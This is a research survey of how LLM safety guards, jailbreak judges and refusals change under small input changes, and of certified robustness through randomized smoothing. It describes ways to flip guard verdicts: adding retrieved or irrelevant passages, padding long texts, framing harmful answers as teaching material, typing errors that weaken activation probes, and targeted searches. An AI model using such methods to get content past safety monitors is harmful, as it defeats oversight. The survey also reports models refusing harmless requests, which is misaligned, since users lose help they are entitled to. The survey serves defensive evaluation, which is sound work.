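A verdict can also flip when someone adds text next to a passage without changing the passage itself. The perturbation rate is then zero, even though the input may be many times longer. For example, adding five 170-word encyclopedia passages to a 50-word request reduces the request to about 6% of the guard model's input. If each added word counts as an edit, this change amounts to 850 edits, so a guarantee that covers only a few edits would not apply.

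Such a change is small only in the sense that the judged passage keeps its meaning. A person asked whether the request is harmful would skip the encyclopedia passages and give the same answer with or without them. Other additions can change what the judged passage means.

### Harmless documents beside a request

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a chatbot information it may not have learned in training. A search program finds documents related to the user's request, and the system gives them to the language model along with the request.

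She and her colleagues tested how such documents affect five guards. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, given Llama Guard's instructions. The researchers added the five Wikipedia passages that a search ranked highest to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The flip rate was the share of requests whose label changed.

The test on answers used 54,179 replies from eight language models. The guard judged each reply twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and its documents.

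On average, the documents flipped 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on requests (3% to 24%, depending on the guard) and 8.4% of their verdicts on answers (5% to 15%).

Every request was harmful, so a flip from "unsafe" to "safe" was a new error and a flip the other way was a correction. On average, 72% of a guard's flips were new errors, and the share of requests the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It flipped on 24% of the requests, and nine in ten of these flips were new errors, so it missed about 19 more requests in every hundred.

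The answers had no ground-truth labels, so She and colleagues checked 30 flips per guard by hand. Overall, 64% were new errors, but the rate varied widely between guards, with 24 of 30 flips for Llama Guard 4 and 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3.

Guards that were stable on requests were not always stable on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable guard on requests and the least stable on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guard on requests but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers.

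A single document caused many flips, and further documents added few. For gpt-oss-20b, the flip rate on answers was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other guards' rates on answers rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points with more documents. On requests, however, more documents made flips more likely to be new errors rather than corrections. For Llama Guard 3, the share of flips that were new errors rose from 50% with one document to 75% with ten.

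Irrelevant passages also flipped judgements. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, the flip rate on answers fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guards. The rate on requests fell for three guards and rose for two. Using a different search program lowered most of the rates, but many judgements still flipped.

They also tested 1,569 harmless requests from collections designed to provoke false alarms. Adding the documents flipped about 14% of these verdicts, but only a third of the flips were new errors. They suggest that harmless documents make the guard more likely to judge a request safe. This looks like better judgement on harmless requests, but it probably also makes the guard miss harmful ones.

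Neither of the two remedies tested helped much. More reasoning before the verdict lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120b by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model reached its length limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate of all five on answers and of three on requests, but for four guards it raised the share of request flips that were errors.

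When the guard checks requests, an operator can avoid the problem by leaving the documents out of its input. This doesn't help if a user pastes a long document into the request itself, or if the documents also need checking.

### Length and the share of harmful text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested much longer additions. They placed short passages, labelled safe or unsafe, inside harmless Wikipedia text and asked 13 guard models to judge the whole. On average, the models detected 76% of the unsafe passages when the whole text had 256 words, but only 25% when it had 32,768. These figures use the stricter setting for models that have two. On average, the models recognised safe texts about equally well at all lengths. A few models stopped giving readable verdicts on long texts, and the experimenters counted these responses as wrong, so not every missed passage was judged "safe".

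The harmful share of a text shrinks as the text gets longer, so Chen and colleagues ran a control that filled the text with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points instead of 51. The shrinking share therefore seems to matter more than length itself, although the copies also gave the guards more harmful text to detect.

She and her colleagues had concluded that length was probably not the main cause of their flips, since adding more documents caused few further flips. The two results may be compatible, because the first passage added changes the proportions most. Adding one 170-word passage to a 50-word request reduces the request's share of the text from 100% to 23%, while adding nine more reduces it by only another 20 points, to 3%. *LongGuard* includes shares below 0.5%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*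 (2025) found a similar weakness in general language models by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues' most effective remedy is to split the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and call the whole text unsafe if any segment is. With the segment size chosen according to the text's length, this raised the average F1 score of six guards on their main test from 64.9% to 82.0%. The method requires more computing, and false alarms can accumulate. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, it would flag 47% of harmless texts of 32,768 words, each of which has 64 segments of 512 words (1 − 0.99^64). F1 takes false alarms into account, so the gain outweighed them in this test.

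### Framing around a harmful answer

Researchers who test chatbots also use language models, called judges, to count how many answers are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One judge was a dedicated classifier, and the other three were general models with only short instructions for the task. Gao then took the answers that each judge had correctly classified as harmful and added four kinds of short, harmless framing, one at a time, without changing the answers.

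| Judge | Share of harmful answers detected | Correct "harmful" verdicts tested | Verdicts changed by at least one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (dedicated) | 97.4% | about 263 | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (general) | 64.8% | 175 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 17.4% | 47 | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (general) | 5.9% | 16 | 100% |

The last column counts a flip on any of four attempts, so it is higher than the rate for one framing. But a single added sentence flipped 39% to 88% of the general models' verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the flipped answers and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 still contained the harmful material.

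The 100% figure comes from only 16 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 100%. Qwen2.5-3B was also a poor judge to begin with, missing about 94% of the harmful answers. A model that calls nearly everything harmless probably flags the few exceptions by only a small margin. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general models, and better wording might have improved both their detection and their stability.

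The classifier's training probably explains much of its advantage. According to *HarmBench* (2024), its developers trained it in 15 rounds, each time adding examples on which it disagreed with GPT-4. In their tests, it correctly classified 95.7% of answers that sound like refusals but contain the harmful material, compared with 50.8% for the original Llama Guard. Gao's framings therefore resembled a case the developers had anticipated, and the answers Gao framed came from the same project's validation set.

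Other dedicated models are much less stable. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four dedicated models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. Adding harmless text before and after each answer left the HarmBench classifier's miss rate for harmful answers at 12%, but raised Llama Guard 3's from 4% to 28% and WildGuard's from 2% to 100%. A long harmless addition after the answer raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24%, and still longer ones raised it to 94%. Rewriting the answers as stories, which changes the judged text itself, raised it from 12% to 36%. Gao flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts with a targeted search that used the classifier's internal calculations to choose the added text.

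General models can also be very stable. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. For most judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the input stayed the same. The table shows the addition that most often flipped each judge's correct verdicts on harmful answers.

| Judge | Type | Highest flip rate for one addition | Disagreement on repeated input |
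|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, longer instructions | general | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shorter instructions | general | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | general | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | general | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | dedicated | 12.3% | 0.3% (with additions) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | dedicated | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Here one dedicated guard flipped far more often than three of the four general models, so the label "dedicated" is a poor guide to stability. The operator's instructions can matter more. Shorter instructions, which asked GPT-4o-mini only whether specific harmful content was present, produced less than a tenth as many flips as longer ones that told it to judge the content and not the tone. Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict lowered its flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

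The general models in Gao's test had at most 7 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues used each company's small or mid-tier models, so neither experiment shows how the largest current models would behave as judges. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the largest models could be much more stable than those Gao tested, but *Style Over Substance* covers only nine additions written by hand, and a search might find more effective ones.

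### When context should change the verdict

All these tests assume that the verdict should stay the same. But a moderator should treat a slur differently when the writer quotes it to condemn it, and a classifier that ignored the surrounding sentences would remove the objection along with the abuse. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) discusses this problem and notes that several platforms recognise such counterspeech in their policies. Checking a text in segments could make the problem worse, because the quotation and the sentence that condemns it may fall in different segments.

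How often quoted text affects a toxicity score depends on the community. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) studied people who had recently joined online hate groups. The researchers removed quoted text and replaced slurs in the replies that opposed hate, but the replies' measured toxicity changed little. Quotation was probably too rare there to explain why the replies scored as toxic.

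The objection applies less to adding an encyclopedia passage, which does not change what a user is asking for, than to adding a sentence that presents an answer as teaching material. That sentence makes a new claim, and some policies might give it weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated additions that make a claim from those that only change the tone. Additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under the longer instructions and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while those that made a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. The tone-only figures are the safer estimate of pure error. Most of the other flips were probably errors too, because all the harmful material was still there and people confirmed 90 of 100 sampled flips as mistakes.

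A test can distinguish proper use of context from instability by separately adding two passages to each text, one that should change the label and one that should not. People first label every combination. A guard that uses context well will change many verdicts after the first kind of addition and few after the second. A guard that ignores context will change none, while one that favours "safe" whenever the text gets longer may change many after both kinds. Some additions of the first kind should make a harmless text harmful, since otherwise a guard that favours "safe" for longer texts could appear to use context well.

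In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on prompts containing slang or events too recent to be in most of the models' training data. They wrote 194 prompts and supplied either the right explanation or one that belonged to another prompt. The right explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and the wrong one caused no notable fall. This is more reassuring than the results for retrieved documents, but flips that offset each other may not change F1. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after the right explanation also tended to do so after the wrong one.

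The judges adapted less well when the safety policy itself changed. On prompts in four languages, two altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently apply the new rules, but associations with the word "unsafe" from training often outweighed those rules.

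Special training may help. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a test for models that process images and text. The test includes pairs of situations in which a change of context changes the correct action. When the rules changed, a specially trained model scored 70.2%, while a general model with 8 billion parameters scored 17.7%. Half of this score depends on choosing the right action in these pairs, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

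## Refusals under small changes to a request

To count a chatbot's refusals, researchers first have to identify them from the text of its replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides refusals into a stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale that explains it. The statement may come at the beginning, middle or end of a reply. Some of the study's sample replies have only a rationale, so a program that looks for stock phrases would miss them.

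Many replies fall between a refusal and an answer. A chatbot may give general information but withhold the details, or ask what the user needs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) therefore uses four labels: complied, partial, refused and clarify. Two judge models labelled each reply, and Jordan checked 100 of the labels by hand, mostly difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of the 100, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of those 89. In seven of the remaining eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal or partial refusal and Jordan considered it an answer, so automatic counts of refusals may be slightly too high.

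Some requests get no reply because the provider's own classifier blocks them. Jordan recorded these separately. If rewording a request removes such a block, the classifier's decision has flipped, not the chatbot's.

A model's free-text answers can also be less sensitive to wording than its forced choices. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to factual questions. This lowered the accuracy of most of the seven models when they had to answer in a single token, but the effects were smaller and mostly not significant when the models could write freely.

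### How often answers change when the prompt does not

A chatbot may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so a change in wording is not always the cause of a flip. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation with 876 harmful prompts and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label.

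| Model | Prompts flipped in 5 runs at temperature 0 | In 5 runs at temperature 1 | In all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Answers varied even at temperature 0, probably because the processor's rounding errors can differ from run to run. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

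Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. Inconsistent labelling therefore accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0.

Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, so in more than half of the flips the model only switched between refusing and partly answering. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm varied that much.

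These rates count a flip anywhere in five or 20 runs, but an experiment on wording usually compares only two answers, one before the change and one after it. Larsen also reports the average share of answers that carry a prompt's most common label, which was 97.7% at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1. The share of pairs of answers that disagree is at most twice the share of answers without that label. If one answer in five differs (20%), for example, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree (40%), and more even splits give less than twice. Two runs of the same prompt therefore disagreed at most 4.6% of the time at temperature 0 and 11.6% at temperature 1. A study that finds no more flips than this after changing the wording has not shown that the wording matters.

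Larger commercial models also vary in whether they refuse the same prompt. Jordan gave 7,664 prompts once to each of six models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol. Jordan then repeated every refused prompt, except the openly harmful ones, four times with the model that had refused it. This produced 18,072 new replies, which implies 4,518 initial refusals. In at least 399 of these cases, or 9%, the model refused in some of the four new replies but not in others. The true share of unstable refusals is probably higher, because this count leaves out prompts that the model refused at first but never again.

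### Typing errors, the answer and the detector

*Latent Undertow* compares models' answers to requests with and without typing errors. It uses 50 harmless and 50 malicious prompts, with two altered versions of each. The light version had about three wrong characters, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a changed full stop. The heavy version had a typo in every second word. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B answered all the versions at temperature 0, and another model compared 594 pairs of answers.

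The model understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of the pairs and gave a substantially equivalent answer in 76.6%. These figures are averages over two versions of the altered prompt, one with light errors and one with heavy errors. With light errors, the model understood the request the same way in about 99% of the pairs and gave a substantially equivalent answer in about 88%. With heavy errors, the figures were 91% and 66%.

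The models reversed a refusal decision in 27 of the 294 malicious pairs (9.2%), with 12 changing to refusal and 15 to compliance. This split is not evidence that typing errors favour compliance, since 27 fair coin tosses would give one at least as uneven about 70% of the time.

Most of the flips probably came from the heavy errors. The study reports flip rates under heavy errors of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen, and presents them as flips towards compliance. With 49 malicious pairs per model, these rates amount to about 22 flips. But only 15 flips went towards compliance, so the rates must include flips towards refusal. The light errors then account for about five flips in 147 pairs, or 3%, compared with 15% for the heavy errors.

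The experimenters do not report repeated answers to the unaltered prompts. Larsen tested two of the same models, and the calculation above gives a limit of 3.0% for Llama and 6.6% for Qwen 3 at temperature 0. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software and labels. Still, ordinary variation could explain all the flips after light errors, though probably not those after heavy ones.

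A model may flip only partly towards compliance. In one of the study's examples, Llama refused a malicious request in a single sentence. When the request contained heavy errors, Llama still declined but then offered general information. The study treats this as a failure of the model's safety training, while Larsen's scheme would probably classify it as a partial answer.

The light errors did far more damage to a detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model calculates internally while processing a text). The experimenters trained probes on Llama to recognise malicious messages, using 168,440 texts from 29 collections. The simplest probe read the activations at the last token of the user's message. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it detected 97.4% of malicious messages that had no errors and 85.4% of those with light errors.

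| What the probe reads | Fall in detection, light errors (points) | Fall in detection, heavy errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The number of errors poorly predicts how much they harm a probe. Three wrong characters harmed the simplest probe more than typos in half of the words did. A typo strongly changes the activations at the mistyped word, but within about ten tokens the effect falls below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads a single position is therefore most sensitive to errors near that position. Averaging over the whole message reduces the effect of a few errors but doesn't help when errors occur throughout the message.

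The most effective remedy for the simplest probe was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. The probe then detected 98.7% of malicious messages that contained light errors. Training the probe on misspelled messages instead of adding text raised detection to 93.8%.

An operator may lose a safeguard without noticing if the detector no longer recognises a request that the model can still interpret. Suppose that a model complies with 100 of 1,000 malicious requests, whether or not they contain typing errors, and that the detector's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. The detector would then miss two or three of those 100 requests without typing errors, and about 15 with them. Tests of the model's answers would not reveal this difference, so the operator has to test the detector separately on misspelled text.

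The evidence for this gap comes from two different sets of texts. The experimenters compared answers on only 100 prompts, while the probe's malicious texts also included messages that try to override a system's instructions. Unfamiliar material was also a much bigger problem for the probe than typing errors. When each of seven collections was left out of training in turn, the probe detected an average of only 38.9% of the malicious messages in the omitted collection, even without added errors and again at a 1% false alarm rate.

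### Instructions shown in a picture

A model that reads images can also refuse because of text in a picture. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on pictures of written instructions, always with the prompt "Describe the image." The benchmark has 1,200 harmful instructions and 1,200 harmless counterparts with the harmful words replaced.

Ren and colleagues made five altered versions of each picture. Four changed the image, using a photograph as background, random visual noise as background, a slight rotation, or a smaller font. The fifth translated the instruction in the picture into Chinese. The prompt stayed the same.

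On the original harmful pictures, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and described the picture directly 29.6% of the time. Its refusal rate varied by more than 25 percentage points across the altered versions, and its description rate varied by the same amount because the two sum to 100%. Its response to at least a quarter of the pictures therefore changed between two of the versions. The rates for the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 percentage points on average.

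The models' different starting refusal rates may explain part of this contrast. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the original harmful pictures, so its rate could fall by at most 2.8 percentage points, whereas GPT-4.1's rate had room to rise or fall. Ren and colleagues conclude that models that refuse more are less robust, but a model with a refusal rate near zero may look stable only because few of its decisions are borderline.

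The family averages hide some large changes. Translation into Chinese lowered GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 0.86 to 0.62, and visual noise raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82. A smaller font may also have made the text hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro to read. In a preliminary test, it lowered the model's score from 0.92 to 0.72 on harmless pictures and from 0.70 to 0.34 on harmful ones.

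When a model flips between refusing to describe a harmful picture and describing it directly, it often replaces one fault with another. A refusal withholds a description that the user may need for a good reason, such as helping someone whose picture mentions self-harm. A direct answer may repeat dangerous text without comment. Ren and colleagues prefer a description with a warning, but even the best model, GPT-5-Nano, gave one for only 12.9% of the harmful pictures.

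### Harmless requests that models refuse

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which the rankings by safety and by wrongful refusals had a correlation of 0.89. A wording change that makes a model more cautious can therefore look like an improvement if a test contains only harmful prompts, as Larsen's does.

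Several benchmarks collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which benchmark researchers use. In Jordan's tests of August 2026, the six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, from 2023, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, from 2025. A model that refuses very few XSTest prompts may therefore still refuse many other harmless requests.

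Refusals are much rarer in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Three models with freely available weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them. Some of these refusals were probably right, because a few harmful prompts may remain in the collection.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests whether refusals of biology research prompts depend on how the request is framed. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts under the standard framing and 86.7% under another. Claude Opus 4.7 was far more consistent, with refusal rates between 94.4% and 100%, but it also refused between 83.3% and 100% of the harmless prompts in the set.

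Testing whether a small rewording causes a wrongful refusal requires several versions of the same harmless request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a collection of about 10,000 prompts for this purpose, in groups of close paraphrases. Because every version is harmless, if a model accepts one and refuses another, the refusal is the error. *Blind Refusal* points out that tests of this kind leave out a harder case, in which someone wants help to get around an unjust or absurd rule. Such a request involves breaking a rule, but refusing it may still be wrong, and people may disagree about which response a reworded version should get.

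## Guarantees that a decision will survive a given number of edits

If a search flips a decision by changing three words, the decision is not guaranteed to survive three edits. A failed search does not prove that no such change exists, as the single-word experiments showed, and it is even weaker evidence when software randomly alters the text before the detector reads it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that this randomness can stop a search from finding changes that very probably exist.

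Running the classifier on every possible edited version of a text would show whether its decision can change, but this is impractical when more than one word can be edited. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the decision stays the same for all versions within a given number of edits, and it can be established without running the classifier on each one. That number of edits is called the certified radius.

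A search and a certificate together bound the largest number of edits that can never flip the decision. If a certificate covers two edits and a search has found a flip at six, that number is between two and five.

If changing one word is known to flip a decision, no certificate can guarantee that the decision will survive even a one-word edit. The methods below therefore use randomized smoothing to build a steadier classifier from the existing one, and certify the new classifier rather than the original.

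### A guarantee from hidden words

The simplest kind of smoothing that Chen and colleagues analyse is random masking. A program makes many copies of a text and, in each copy, replaces each token by a mask symbol with probability β, independently of the others. A detector then labels every copy as harmful or harmless. The smoothed score p is the share of copies labelled harmful, and the smoothed decision is "harmful" if p reaches the threshold.

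Suppose that someone changes d tokens of a harmful text. There are two kinds of copy to consider.

- With probability β^d, a copy hides all d changed tokens. It then looks exactly the same whether it came from the original or the altered text, so the detector gives it the same label.
- With probability 1 − β^d, at least one changed token is visible, and the detector might do anything. At worst, it labelled all such copies harmful before the change and labels none of them harmful afterwards.

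The score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d, which gives

score after the change ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

The certified radius is the largest number of edits, d, for which the right-hand side still reaches the threshold. Within that radius, the decision stays the same regardless of which tokens someone changes, what they replace them with, or how they search for the changes.

For example, let β be 0.9, p be 0.99 and the threshold be 0.5. The chance that a copy hides all six changed tokens is 0.9^6 = 0.531, so the score after the change is at least 0.99 − 0.469 = 0.521. With seven changed tokens, the minimum is 0.468, which is below the threshold, so the certified radius is six. If β is only 0.5, a single changed token lowers the minimum to 0.49 and the radius is zero.

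The drawback of the larger radius is that the detector has to classify the text from only a tenth of it. The table shows the effect on a 20-token comment, again with a threshold of 0.5.

| Chance of hiding a token (β) | Tokens left on average | Certified radius if the score is 0.99 | Highest score if one token carries the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
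| 0.95 | 1 | 13 | 0.05 |

If a comment is hateful only because of one slur, and the program hides 90% of the tokens in each copy, the slur is visible in one copy out of ten. Unless the detector guesses, the score can't exceed 0.10, and the comment passes the filter even if nobody has altered it.

Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to texts in which several tokens carry the harm. If K is the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a text harmless, a copy that hides all K should look harmless, so the score is at most 1 − β^K. With β at 0.9, a score of 0.99 requires K to be at least 44. The worked example is therefore realistic for a long text that makes its harmful point many times, but not for a short insult.

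Choosing a different β doesn't solve the problem. Together, the two formulas imply that the guaranteed score after one change is at most β − β^K. When K is 4, this is at most about 0.47 for any β. At a threshold of 0.5, a text with four or fewer such tokens therefore can't be certified against even one change unless the detector can predict what the program has hidden.

Chen and colleagues show that this guarantee is as strong as possible if p is all we know about the detector, because some imaginable detector has the score p and behaves as badly as the guarantee allows. A stronger guarantee has to use other facts about the real detector, such as its score on other texts.

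### Results for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Their detectors were language models, all from 2024 or earlier, instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The program altered each token with probability 0.1, either by hiding it or by replacing it with a random token. Another model then repaired the altered copy before the detector read it. The table gives the average certified radius in tokens.

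| Detector | Tokens hidden | Tokens replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The best detectors thus kept their verdict under any substitution of about two tokens. But these radii depend on a threshold of only 0.000046, so the smoothed detector classifies a text as harmful if 46 copies in a million look harmful. With β at 0.1, the highest score that the formula for hidden tokens can guarantee is 0.1 after one change and 0.01 after two, which is too low for an ordinary threshold. Chen and colleagues found an average radius of zero when they recalculated the results for three of the detectors with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5.

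The threshold was chosen by running the detector on harmless prompts, with 100,000 altered copies of each. If none of a prompt's copies looks harmful, then with 99% confidence the true share of altered copies that look harmful is below 0.000046. The results don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag other harmless texts, because the same prompts were used to choose the threshold.

The guarantee also covers only "harmful" verdicts. For a harmless text, the formula for hidden tokens allows the score to rise by up to 1 − β^d, which is 0.9 for a single changed token. This is far above the threshold, so no "harmless" verdict gets a certificate. A platform using this detector could prove that certain small edits would not get a harmful post past it, but could not prove that an innocent post would stay online after a small edit.

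In another test, Llama-3-8B reached an average radius of 6.41 with random replacements. The experimenters kept the first ten tokens of each request, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and then replaced each later token with probability 0.25. The radius counts substitutions after the first ten tokens. The proof doesn't cover additions that make the text longer, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a writer adds six tokens.

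The radius grows as the program hides more of the tokens after the first ten. It averaged 12.35 when the program hid half of them and was infinite when it hid them all. In the second case the detector reads only the first ten tokens, so no later change can affect its decision, even one that makes the request harmless.

### When the decision ought to change

A larger radius is not always better, because enough edits change a text's meaning, and a sensible moderator would then change the label. Chen and colleagues call the resulting limit the Human Bound. If replacing K particular tokens removes the harmful meaning, a correct decision can be guaranteed to survive at most K − 1 replacements. For example, if a request is harmful because of one token naming an action and another naming its target, and replacing both makes it harmless, K is 2 and the Human Bound is 1.

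The Human Bound averaged 2.12 tokens over the 50 requests, so GPT-4o's average radius of 2.02 is almost as large as it should be. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues determined K for each request themselves, without having anyone repeat the work independently.

One of their systems, in which GPT-4o filled in the hidden words and Llama-3-8B judged the result, exceeded the limit with an average radius of 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from the surrounding words even after the harmful ones were gone. The certificate then guarantees that the detector will keep flagging some texts that a person would consider harmless after the edits.

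For a comment that is hateful because of a single slur, K is 1 and the Human Bound is zero, so a certified radius of even one would guarantee a mistake.

For long texts, by contrast, the certificates fall far short of the Human Bound. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the requests by repeating each one five times, the average Human Bound rose to 14.60, but Llama-3-8B's average certified radius was only 6.84 with a quarter of the tokens hidden. At that β and threshold, the masking formula can't certify more than seven substitutions, however long the text is.

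### Insertions, deletions and longer texts

Chen and colleagues' certificates cover only substitutions, because inserting a word shifts every later word by one place and the masked copies no longer match. Huang and colleagues' *AdaptDel* avoids this problem by deleting words at random instead of masking them, so texts of different lengths can produce identical copies. For example, "you are all idiots" and "you are idiots" can both be reduced to "you idiots".

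If the program deletes each word with a fixed probability β, the guarantee takes a different form for each operation. As before, p is the share of copies that receive the original label.

- Substituting d words leaves a score of at least p − (1 − β^d), as with masks.
- Inserting d words leaves at least β^d × p. A copy loses all the inserted words with probability β^d, and what remains is an ordinary copy of the original.
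- Removing d words leaves at least 1 − (1 − p)/β^d. This is the insertion argument in reverse, since the original is the shortened text with d words inserted.

With β at 0.9, p at 0.99 and a threshold of 0.5, the decision survives any six substitutions, any six insertions or any 37 removals. A certificate that covers all three operations must hold for the worst mixture of them, so its radius is six edits.

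These edits are whole words, so a misspelling is one substitution, however many letters are wrong.

Earlier versions of this method used the same deletion rate for every text. But a long text usually contains more evidence for its label than a short one. Thirteen words picked at random from a 400-word complaint may well show that the writer is unhappy, whereas a 20-word comment reduced by the same proportion has less than one word left. *AdaptDel* therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. For restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, which average 134 words, the rate for a text of n words is

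max(0.9, 1 − 13/n).

Reviews of at least average length keep about 13 words on average, regardless of length. At 400 words the deletion rate is 96.75%, and the largest possible radius for substitutions rises from 6 to 20. Inserting or removing a word changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate, so the simple formulas no longer hold. The program instead checks every mixture of insertions, removals and substitutions at each radius. A variant called AdaptDel+ groups the texts by length and finds by trial how many words to keep for each group.

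Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, the small model also used in the single-word experiments, on four tasks: predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting spam, and detecting unreliable news. The last three columns each give the accuracy, then the average certified radius in words. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

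| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

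Huang and colleagues report an average gain of over 50% in the certified radius over earlier methods. Most of the gain comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and news, where the radius more than doubled. The basic version gained 14% to 32% over the fixed rate.

They also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million. Nearly all of the added texts are nonsense that nobody would write.

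The reported loss of accuracy, 0 to 2%, is likewise relative to other smoothed models, and AdaptDel+ loses slightly more than that on Yelp and about three points on news. An operator who switched from an ordinary classifier to *AdaptDel* would lose 12 points of accuracy on Yelp and over 5 on film reviews, but only 0.3 on spam.

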